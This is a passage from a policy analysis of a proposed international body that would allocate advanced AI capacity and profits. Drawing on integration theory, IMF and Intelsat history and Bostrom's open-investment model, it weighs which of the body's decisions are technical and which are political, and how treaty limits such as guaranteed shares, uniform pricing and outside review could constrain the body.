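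Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, doubted that technical tasks would stay separate from politics even where cooperation succeeded. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which put both industries in six countries under a common authority in 1952. A common market in coal could not work properly if railways charged more to carry foreign coal, so the authority also had to deal with freight rates. Businesses, trade unions and officials who found the authority useful then pressed for more integration. In 1957 the six countries agreed to create a general common market and a joint organisation for atomic energy.

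Haas called this process spillover. Niemann and Schmitter explain that, like Mitrany, he emphasized technocratic decisions and gradual change. But Haas expected the experts' work to attract interest groups and politicians, who would fight over what the institutions did next. The IMF's move from budget deficits into pensions and courts fits this pattern.

But governments can resist spillover. In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle kept French ministers away from the European Council of Ministers for about six months, partly to stop the spread of majority voting. Haas later acknowledged that he had underestimated such leaders. The Universal Postal Union has coordinated international mail since the 1870s without gaining influence over much else.

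Even the Postal Union could not avoid disputes over money. It sets what post offices pay each other to deliver foreign mail, and its low rates for developing countries also applied to China. In 2018 the United States announced it would leave, and the next year the Union agreed to let the country set its own rates. The price of an otherwise technical service can still move money from one country to another, and an allocating body would face that problem from the start.

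### Efficiency and redistribution

Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist, argued that experts can legitimately pursue Pareto improvements, which make some people better off and nobody worse off, without an electoral mandate, but that redistribution requires majority consent. He described the European Union as mainly a regulator that corrects market failures, such as pollution that costs the polluter nothing. A good correction produces a Pareto improvement, but Majone argued that elected majorities would tend to bend the rules in their own favour.

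Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, accept the principle but think few policies fit it. They place policies on a continuum, with court rulings and product safety standards near the efficient end, followed by interest rates and competition policy, then most market regulation, and public spending at the redistributive end. Opening a market may benefit most consumers but ruin firms that used to sell only at home. They also warn that producers lobby independent regulators heavily and often gain influence over them. An allocating body would be especially vulnerable to such pressure because it would sell the product it regulated.

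Majone himself came to think that the European Commission was doing much besides regulating and lacked the legitimacy for it. He thought the legitimacy problems of the European Central Bank (ECB) were more manageable. But in August 2011, when Italy was struggling to borrow, the ECB's president and his designated successor wrote to the Italian government asking for tighter pension rules, new rules on dismissing workers and the privatisation of local services. Days later, the ECB began buying Italian bonds. The ECB's main legal task was to keep prices stable, but its officials used the government's urgent need for its help to ask for changes that would make some Italians worse off.

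### Ability, effort and a cake for three

Economists have also studied which tasks voters should give to officials and which to politicians. Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, start from the different rewards of the two jobs. Senior officials want other professionals to think they are talented, whereas politicians want to do just well enough to win the next election. Outsiders see only the results, which depend on ability, effort and luck.

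The main trade-off is between ability and effort. Officials are the better choice when ability matters more, or when nobody can be sure that the person in charge has it. Politicians are better when effort matters more and ability varies little. In the model, each adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the expected reward:

official: marginal cost of effort = v/(v + n)

politician: marginal cost of effort = 1/√(2π(v + n))

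Here v is the variance of ability and n the variance of luck. If the total cost of effort is half its square and n is 1, the formulas give these levels of effort:

| Variance of ability | Official's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

When ability varies widely, good results are better evidence of talent, so the official works harder to achieve them. The politician works less, because re-election then depends more on talent and less on effort. People probably differ widely in how well they can manage a large network of data centres, which favours giving that job to officials.

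Alesina and Tabellini then ask who should divide a cake worth 300 among three voters. An official with instructions to be fair gives each voter 100. A politician needs only two votes, so he gives two voters 150 each and the third nothing. An official without clear instructions might do anything, including giving all 300 to one person. A voter who doesn't know which share they will get receives 100 on average in every case, but the risk differs. If the voter's utility is the square root of the amount they receive, their expected utility is 10 with the fair official, 8.2 with the politician and 5.8 with an official who gives everything to one voter at random.

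A cautious voter should therefore trust an official with redistribution only if somebody can write a fair rule beforehand and the official will follow it. India provides some evidence that this can work. Its independent Finance Commission divides revenue among the states by criteria set in advance, and Stuti Khemani found that its transfers fit the stated aims of fairness better than those of the Planning Commission, which included politicians. Alesina and Tabellini (2003), an earlier version under the same title, generally assigned conflicts over redistribution to politicians, but the later article calls the answer ambiguous.

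The model leaves open what a fair rule for countries would be. Its three voters are identical, so an equal split is the obvious choice, but countries differ in population, income and need. Officials could faithfully apply either the draft AI treaty's rule or a pure population rule, but a small island would receive far less under the population rule. Voters in the model can also dismiss a politician who disappoints them, while a non-member country could not remove anyone from the allocating body.

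Politicians have a selfish reason to keep control over redistribution, because it helps them build winning coalitions. The governments that set up an allocating body might also keep control over allocation, even if most countries would prefer an impartial staff with a fixed rule.

### A right to rule without elections

Some decisions will remain political however carefully the founders write the rules. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) describes a widening gap between the power of international institutions and the justification of their right to govern. It critically analyzes one well-known attempt to close that gap, *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), in which Buchanan and Keohane ask when people have good reason to respect an institution's rules even if they disagree with some of them.

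They do not think the consent of governments is enough. Many governments abuse their own citizens, and a weak democracy can hardly refuse to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) if staying out would do it serious economic harm. The same would apply to a country that needed advanced AI. Nor do they require a world democracy, since there is no global electorate or parliament to support one. Instead they propose several tests:

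- The institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights.
- It must not persist in violating basic human rights.
- It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better.
- Its conduct should match its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite Stone's study of IMF lending in Africa as an example of failure on this point.
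- It should give outsiders reliable information and public reasons for its decisions, so that they can challenge its conduct and even its goals.

Most of these are strong presumptions rather than absolute requirements. An institution that fails one might still be legitimate if the alternatives were terrible and it was able and willing to improve.

The nine founders in Forethought's draft treaty are all democracies, so the body would begin with a good deal of democratic consent. But Buchanan and Keohane warn that democratic states tend to be rich, and that accountability to them may work against the world's poorest people. They also compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, because in both cases outsiders can reasonably suspect the worst. Secret thresholds for testing AI models would invite that suspicion, but Buchanan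 and Keohane allow exceptions to openness, and some details of a security test could help an attacker.

A monopoly can pass the test of benefits too easily. If an allocating body banned others from training comparable models, its customers would have no feasible alternative, so it could charge a very high price and still leave them better off than they would be without advanced AI. A fair comparison would include the suppliers that might have existed without the ban, but nobody could observe them. Passing the other tests would give the body a better claim to make political decisions, but it would not make those decisions technical.

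### The body's decisions, sorted

Each of the body's regular decisions includes some work that its staff could do using evidence and some choices that only its members or the people affected have the standing to make.

| Decision | What staff can establish | What people have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring capacity | How much work the data centres can do with a given model | How much capacity to keep spare |
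| Forecasting demand | How much customers are likely to want, and how uncertain that is | How bad a shortage is compared with idle equipment |
| Priority in shortage | Which work can wait without harm | Whose urgent work waits |
| Eligibility | Whether a country broke a stated limit | The limit, the standard of proof and the penalty |
| Division of profits | How much the body earned | Who gets the money, and how much to reinvest |
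| Security checks | Whether an attack works and what harm it could do | How much risk to accept, and who pays to reduce it |

**Capacity** comes closest to being a technical question, but engineers still need to know which model the chips will run. The same data centre might answer a billion simple requests a day with a small model or 100 million with a large one, and countries may disagree about which is more useful. They may also disagree about how much spare capacity to keep. Many American electricity planners aim to limit shortages to one day in ten years. Engineers can calculate how many power stations that requires, but choosing the target means judging how much everyone should pay to avoid a blackout.

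**Forecasts** contain a similar judgement. A standard formula for planning under uncertainty says that capacity should be enough to meet demand with a probability of

s/(s + w)

where s is the harm from each missing unit and w is the cost of each idle one. If these are $9 and $1, the body should build enough to meet demand nine times out of ten. If the harm is only $3, three times out of four is enough. Statisticians can turn that probability into a number of chips once somebody has put a value on s. If they use what customers would pay to avoid a shortage, advertisers in a rich country may count for more than clinics in a poor one. Past use is also a poor guide to what a country needs if it previously could not afford access.

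**Setting priorities in a shortage** is a technical decision as long as some work can move to a quieter hour without harming anyone. Once every remaining request is urgent, any choice will harm someone. Staff would also struggle to judge urgency on the facts alone, because each government would have a reason to call its own requests urgent. Staff would have to compare a tax office in one country with a port in another, and so judge what each economy most needed.

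**Eligibility** depends partly on facts that inspectors can check, such as how many chips a country has and how much electricity those chips use, but tracing a cyber attack to a government is much harder. Suppose investigators suspect a hundred countries, are 80% sure about each, and are right about 80% of the time. If the body cuts off all hundred, it punishes about twenty innocent countries. If it waits for 95% certainty, it punishes fewer innocent countries but leaves more attackers with access. Better evidence reduces both errors, but it cannot settle how many innocent countries the body may cut off to stop one guilty one. Under either threshold, most of the people who lose access had no part in the attack.

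The choice of how to calculate profits isn't purely technical, because it affects how much countries receive. If the body owns $600 billion worth of new chips, spreading their cost evenly over three years reduces annual profit by $200 billion, while spreading it over six reduces it by $100 billion. Under the draft treaty's 10% reserve, that difference could change that year's payments to countries in good standing by $10 billion. Evidence about how long chips last can narrow the disagreement over which period to use, but it has no bearing on who should receive the profit.

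Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, marks this limit explicitly. The paper calculates how productive AI must become before a government can finance a large payment to the public. With the rest of the economy held fixed, the threshold is proportional to

[b/(Θ(1 − c))]^0.66

where b is the payment as a share of GDP, Θ is the share of AI income that reaches the public through taxes, public ownership or similar claims, and c is the share lost to running costs. With American figures, a payment of 11% of GDP requires AI to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation at the tasks it takes over. The threshold falls to 3.2 times if the public share rises from roughly 15% to a third, or to 3.3 times if the payment is only 5% of GDP.

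These equations show whether there is enough money. Nayebi says that they do not identify the best payment, the best way to deliver it or the right recipients, and uses 11% only as a benchmark. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* argues that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, but leaves the means of delivery to further research. Even together, the two works would not give an allocating body a formula, because an entitlement to some benefit does not determine how much each person should get.

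### When a security test excludes a competitor

Security checks are the hardest to classify, because a single finding can both protect the public and enrich the body. Suppose an outside company offers a cheaper model, and the body's staff find that it helps users write attack software. Its customers spend $10 billion a year on it and would have to pay the body $14 billion for equivalent service. If the body bans the model, those customers lose $4 billion a year and the body gains their business, even if the staff tested it honestly. The ban may still be right, but it isn't a technical decision, because test results alone cannot show that the extra safety is worth $4 billion a year or that these customers should pay for it.

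Experts can narrow the dispute by running the same test on the body's own models, much as Anthropic did with weaker models after the cut-off of June 2026. If the body's own models failed in the same way, banning the competitor's models would do little to stop attackers, and the competitor's customers could fairly suspect a commercial motive. If only the competitor's models failed, the case for a ban would be stronger, although the body's staff might have chosen, perhaps without noticing, a test that their own models were likely to pass.

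A long trade dispute shows how much expert assessment can leave unsettled. From 1989 the European Community banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which kept out much American beef. WTO judges ruled in 1998 that the ban was not based on a proper risk assessment. The Europeans kept it and accepted retaliatory tariffs, partly because many consumers did not want the meat whatever the assessment found. The ban also applied to European farmers, so it was not openly discriminatory, but American ranchers had more to lose because they used the hormones widely. A rule that powerful models may run only in very large, heavily guarded data centres could likewise apply to everyone but exclude only the allocating body's smaller competitors.

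## What could keep an allocating body from governing its members' economies?

Some decisions about AI will stay political whoever makes them, but the founders of an allocating body can limit which ones it can make. They could guarantee countries' shares in advance, open ownership of the supplier to anyone, require equal terms for every customer, make the agreement temporary, or let outsiders review the body's conduct. A seller also has less power over customers who can buy elsewhere, so these limits matter most if the alternatives are poor or the treaty forbids them.

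### Guaranteed shares

A treaty could give each country a fixed percentage of the body's profits or computing capacity and require the body to deliver that share regardless of what the country's government did. The staff could then not demand policy changes by threatening to withhold it. The IMF distributed its reserve assets this way in 2021, even to governments on bad terms with its largest shareholder. The allocating body would still have some influence over incomes, because it would decide how much profit to pay out and how much capacity to reserve for training new models.

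Even a partial guarantee could remove most of the pressure. Suppose AI is worth $10 million a day to a country with no other supplier, and the treaty guarantees 60% of its usual supply. If every request were equally valuable, losing the rest would cost $4 million a day. But the government would presumably serve hospitals and the power grid before advertisers, so the loss might be only $1 million or $2 million a day.

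Access is harder to guarantee than money. A body that owed a country 1% of the body's computing capacity could supply a model two years out of date, so the treaty would have to guarantee everyone the same models on the same date. The treaty would also have to specify whether countries may resell capacity they do not use. Resale would bring income to a country with few computers, but it would also let a government that the body distrusted buy capacity from a friendly country.

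Such promises can be weaker than they look. Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when oil income was low, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend needed annual approval like other spending. The profit reserve in Forethought's draft treaty has a similar weakness, because the founders could vote to shrink it. A safer rule would require a country's consent before cutting its share, as the IMF already does for quotas.

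The drawback is that every government gets the money, including those that jail their opponents, and the body cannot withhold it to stop a dangerous AI project.

### Ownership open to anyone

A share in a company is another kind of secure claim. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of very advanced AI, would rely on shares instead of allocation by treaty. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave development to one or more companies and encourage people, pension funds and governments worldwide to invest in them. Courts already know how to protect shareholders, and influential people who own shares have a personal reason to oppose a government that tries to seize the company. Bostrom argues that the industry is already fairly close to this model, since anyone can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, although a few people control both.

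Open investment would remove the power to decide which countries deserve a share of the profits, but it would not change who makes most of the other decisions. Bostrom assumes that the company chooses what to develop, whom to sell it to, what to charge and what limits to place on its use.

Many countries could not afford a large stake in AI companies. To own a share of a $10 trillion company proportional to its share of the world's population, a country would have to invest $1,250 per inhabitant. That is under 2% of a year's GDP per head in the United States, about half in India and nearly all of it in Ethiopia. The share price already includes the profits that investors expect, so buyers would not get a bargain. The shares would work more like insurance, paying out most if AI companies did unexpectedly well, which might be when workers lost most.

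Bostrom concedes that each person in a poor country would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. He compares the models by their Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 if one person owns everything. Global wealth has a coefficient of 0.89, and share ownership probably 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned only by Americans, in equal shares, would have a coefficient of 0.96. Open investment is therefore slightly more equal than an American national project, but far less equal than an equal payment to every person, which would have a coefficient of 0. Bostrom suggests that charities and public funds could buy shares for the poor, but someone would have to give them the money.

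Votes could be much more concentrated than profits. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand. If 1% of the shares had a thousand votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1% would cast 91% of the votes. He would let everyone buy the ordinary shares but might restrict those with more votes to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. He adds that the United States could offer other countries the right to buy thousand-vote shares in exchange for concessions, such as joining its export restrictions. Governments would then be changing policy to get votes instead of access.

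The company's home government also keeps a great deal of power, since it can tax the profits first, block a product or forbid its export. A Kenyan pension fund might own part of a company and Kenyan hospitals still be unable to use its best models.

### One price for everyone

Forethought modelled its draft on the satellite organisation Intelsat. Intelsat's charter, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), required it to charge all applicants the same rate for the same type of use, so it could not give an ally a discount or charge more to an island that had no other connection to the world. An assembly in which each state had one vote checked its general rules for discrimination.

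The treaty also tied ownership to use. A member that accounted for 5% of the traffic put up about 5% of the capital and received about 5% of the return. So if Intelsat raised its prices, each member got back as an owner roughly what it lost as a customer, and no group of members could profit much by overcharging the rest. Forethought's draft AI treaty has no such link. If higher prices added $100 billion to what customers paid, a country that used 5% of the AI and owned 1% of the equity would pay $5 billion more and get back at most $1 billion.

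Intelsat charged equal rates, but these did not always reach the people making the calls, because it mostly sold to national telephone authorities. These were often monopolies, and each set its own prices for the public. An AI body that sold through governments could have the same problem.

Competitors can also undermine a uniform price by serving only the customers who are cheapest to serve. Suppose a call costs $2 to carry on a busy route and $12 to a remote island. If nine calls in ten use busy routes, a uniform price of $3 covers the total cost. A rival that serves only the busy routes can charge $2.50 and take those customers, and the islanders then have to pay $12 or lose their service.

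Intelsat's case was milder. Katkin (2005), in *Communication Breakdown?*, points out that one satellite can cover up to a third of the earth, so adding a remote customer costs very little. Routes that no other carrier served brought in only about 8% of Intelsat's American revenue. The Clinton White House's *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services* judged that the hidden subsidy to poor countries was probably small and that direct aid would serve them better.

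Competition at first made Intelsat's equal-price rule more valuable to poor countries. As regional satellites and then undersea cables drove prices down in rich countries, Intelsat had to offer the same cuts to countries with no other supplier. Forethought reports that they would otherwise have paid much more. But the rule became less attractive to members with other choices. *Competition in International Satellite Communications*, a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, records that many members thought universal service at equal prices made it harder for them to compete. In *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Johnson expected Intelsat to come under financial stress and advised it to stop basing its prices on average worldwide costs.

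Intelsat could not keep its strongest member, the United States, from encouraging rivals. In November 1984 President Reagan declared that satellite systems separate from Intelsat were in the American national interest. Two months later all 108 other members supported a resolution urging governments not to take part in separate systems linking the United States and Europe. American regulators authorised them anyway. In 2000 Congress required Intelsat to privatise, and the satellites passed to a private company in July 2001.

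Members left a small treaty organisation in place to protect the poorest customers. Under its supervision, the new company signed contracts that froze prices for them until 2013. In 2000, 69 countries qualified because they had low incomes or few telephone lines. The income limit was $755 per person, so Bolivia, at $950, could not qualify by income. The company also came under American law, including any future sanctions. Katkin thought Washington was unlikely to use that law to disconnect a country, partly because of American commitments at the World Trade Organization.

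An AI body could apply the same rule more easily in one respect, because the cost of answering a request depends little on where the customer lives. But a strictly uniform price would rule out discounts for poor countries. A maximum price, with discounts that follow a published income scale, would protect them better without letting officials choose whom to favour. The treaty would also have to define types of use. Otherwise the body could class AI for state banks as a separate type and discourage state banking by charging ten times as much for it, while still obeying the rule.

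### Agreements that run out

A temporary agreement stops the founders from turning an early advantage into a permanent one. Intelsat's interim terms of 1964 favoured the United States, which in return promised to negotiate permanent ones later with every member taking part. The changes were large:

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1%, and never below 50.5% | At most 40% on the governing board |
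| One vote per state | No | Yes, in the Assembly |
| Management | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition to 1979 |
| Separate satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a review |

Even under the interim terms, the most important decisions needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American ones. Because voting shares depended on use, the American share on the board had fallen to about 22% by 1999.

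The interim terms stayed in force until the permanent ones replaced them, about three years later than planned. A country that likes the existing terms can therefore gain by negotiating slowly. An AI treaty could discourage this by setting a default, such as cutting the largest member's votes to 40% if the parties have not agreed by the deadline.

American negotiators accepted the bargain partly because they expected their technological lead to shrink. They cared most about the early choices, such as the type of satellite, and gave up votes they might well have lost anyway. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its lead in AI is growing.

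Suppose a country could negotiate 60% of the votes today. Promising to accept 40% in ten years is a good deal if it expects that it could get only 30% by then. But if it expects that it could get 90%, keeping the promise would mean giving up 50 percentage points, and there may be no one able to enforce it. Forethought's draft would set permanent terms within five years of AGI, which might be when the leader is furthest ahead.

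Other countries have more to bargain with now than Europe had in 1964. The United States needs chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands, at least until it has enough chips or an industry of its own. Its allies would do well to settle the permanent terms before then.

A device that Bostrom suggests for protecting foreign investors could also help enforce a promise to renegotiate. Data centres would run only while enough countries kept sending them coded messages. If nine countries had keys and the machines needed messages from four of them, any six countries could shut the machines down, but five could not. A shutdown would also stop the AI in those countries' own hospitals, and the host government might try to replace the hardware.

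Even if everyone keeps their promises, temporary terms prevent a health ministry from planning confidently beyond the next negotiation and may lead investors to want a higher return for the risk.

### Review by outsiders

The World Bank's Board created an Inspection Panel in 1993 to hear complaints from people affected by the Bank's projects. The Panel has three members of different nationalities, who may not work for the Bank afterwards. According to Devex's *What you need to know about the World Bank's Inspection Panel*, the Panel recommends whether to investigate a complaint, and the Board approves or refuses. Neither the Bank's managers nor the people who complained see the Panel's report before the Board does.

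The World Bank's Inspection Panel can find that staff broke the Bank's own policies, but it cannot cancel a loan or strike out a condition. Its findings can still influence the Bank's decisions. In 1995, after the Panel's first investigation, the Bank's president withdrew support for the Arun III dam in Nepal.

The Bank's directors also decide what the Panel may do. A World Bank resolution (2020) restated the Panel's mandate, and Devex's *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff* reported that the Panel would gain monitoring and verification powers. The World Bank's *2025 Accountability Resolution* (2025) followed another change to the complaints system. Reformers can use this control over the mandate to strengthen the Panel, but directors who dislike its findings could use it to weaken the Panel.

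The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office chooses its own subjects, mostly studies past work and reports to the Board. It does not hear individual complaints, and its terms of reference require it to avoid interfering in current programmes. The office criticised the IMF's structural conditions in 2007, but this led to no lasting reduction in their number. It can embarrass the IMF and give critics evidence, but only the Board can change the policy.

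Courts can overturn decisions, but international organisations are often immune from lawsuits. In 1991 an American appeals court rejected a competitor's antitrust claim over the conduct of Intelsat and COMSAT because both were immune. An allocating body would probably ask for similar protection, with some reason, because without it judges in any member country could try to run the body.

For AI, a review would also have to be quick. A supplier can end access within hours, and a report a year later would not help a hospital that had already lost its diagnostic system. The treaty could instead delay any cut-off until an independent panel had ruled, with an exception for accounts taking part in an attack. The delay would make the threat of a cut-off much weaker, but it would give a guilty government time to copy what it needed.

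### The case for conditions

Supporters of strategic benefit sharing would object that these limits could make the world less safe. All countries may gain if everyone develops AI carefully, but each has an incentive to cut corners while others follow the rules. Dennis and colleagues describe how making access to benefits conditional on joining a safety agreement could weaken that incentive. A country that expected a reliable share of the gains might also see less reason to race for the lead. The usual model is the nuclear bargain, in which most states renounced nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and other promises.

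An entitlement that nobody can ever withdraw cannot enforce such a bargain, because a government would keep its payments even if inspectors were certain to catch it breaking the rules. Under Forethought's formula for the reserve, a country of 200 million people might receive $15 billion a year. Suppose its government could gain $10 billion a year from a secret AI project that broke the rules, but would lose the $15 billion if inspectors found the project. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss would be $7.5 billion, which would not deter a government that cared only about money. With an 80% chance, the expected loss would be $12 billion, more than the government would gain from the project.

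This is a good argument for some conditions, but it does not justify leaving the list open. A state that gives up its own AI programme becomes more dependent on the body and will worry about what the body might demand next. A believable promise to add no further conditions would make it easier for that state to sign. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could first restrict trade in AI and then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. A recipient would then have to make concessions to get AI that it could previously buy.

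### A short, closed list

A compromise would be to make access depend on a few safety conditions and nothing else. The treaty might require a country to:

- declare its large data centres and admit inspectors;
- train no model above an agreed limit without permission;
- refrain from stealing models or attacking other members' data centres.

The body would have no authority over taxes, pensions, labour law or the ownership of companies. A government could nationalise every bank in the country and keep its access to advanced AI.

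Somebody would still have to decide whether a country had broken a condition. If the members voted, their political ties would affect the result. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology, under American pressure, exempted India from their usual requirements although it had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors could establish the facts and leave the ruling to an independent tribunal, but a powerful member could disable the tribunal. By blocking the appointment of judges, the United States has kept the World Trade Organization's appeal court from hearing cases since December 2019. An AI treaty would need a way to fill vacancies on its tribunal without the largest member's consent.

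The body could hold a suspended country's money in trust until that country complied, so that the other members would not profit from finding it guilty. After two years, the country of 200 million would have $30 billion in trust, giving its government a growing reason to admit the inspectors.

Keeping the list of conditions short is harder than writing it. If two-thirds of the votes were enough to add a condition, the nine founders in Forethought's draft could add one by themselves. If every member had to agree, one government could block a response to a danger that nobody had foreseen. A possible compromise is to let a large majority of both votes and countries adopt an emergency condition that lapses after a year unless they renew it.

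The conditions could also become stricter without any being added, for example each time the body lowered the limit on training. The terms "attack" and "large data centre" can also come to cover more. A treaty might leave less room for this if it set the limit by a published test of what a model can do rather than by computing power, but someone would still have to choose the test.

The IMF and the World Bank exceeded similar limits, but each lender interpreted its own rules. A closed list in a treaty, with outside judges, would be a stronger barrier than either lender had. It would work only if the largest members accepted rulings against themselves or their allies.

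Many countries may also have little say in what goes on the list. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations report on seven recent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none.

### Without an allocating body

Without an allocating body, companies and governments would still hold power over AI in the world economy. Companies already choose which countries to serve and what customers may do with their models. A single government can overrule them, as the American cut-off of June 2026 showed. A competitive market allocates AI by price, which favours the customers who can pay most.

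| Who decides | What restrains them | What a poor country can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Rivals, shareholders and home governments | Probably lower prices and free models, but no share of profits |
| One government | Its voters and courts, and the allies it needs | Whatever it can negotiate |
| An allocating body with few limits | The votes of its largest members | Benefits while it stays in good standing |
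| An allocating body with strong limits | The treaty, independent judges and a renegotiation date | A fixed share, if powerful members obey the treaty |

Markets have done better than this comparison may suggest. Dennis and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. With several suppliers, a country can refuse one company's terms and still have capable AI. But no supplier owes that country anything, and a market alone does little to stop a dangerous project.

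While good substitutes remain only months behind the best models, a poor country may have more freedom without an allocating body, even if it receives less money. But if one company or one government is likely to end up with the only advanced AI, a body with guaranteed shares and independent judges would give other countries rights that they would otherwise lack. If its founders also want to ban rival development, they are asking those countries to give up their other suppliers, so the guarantees should be in force before the ban begins.
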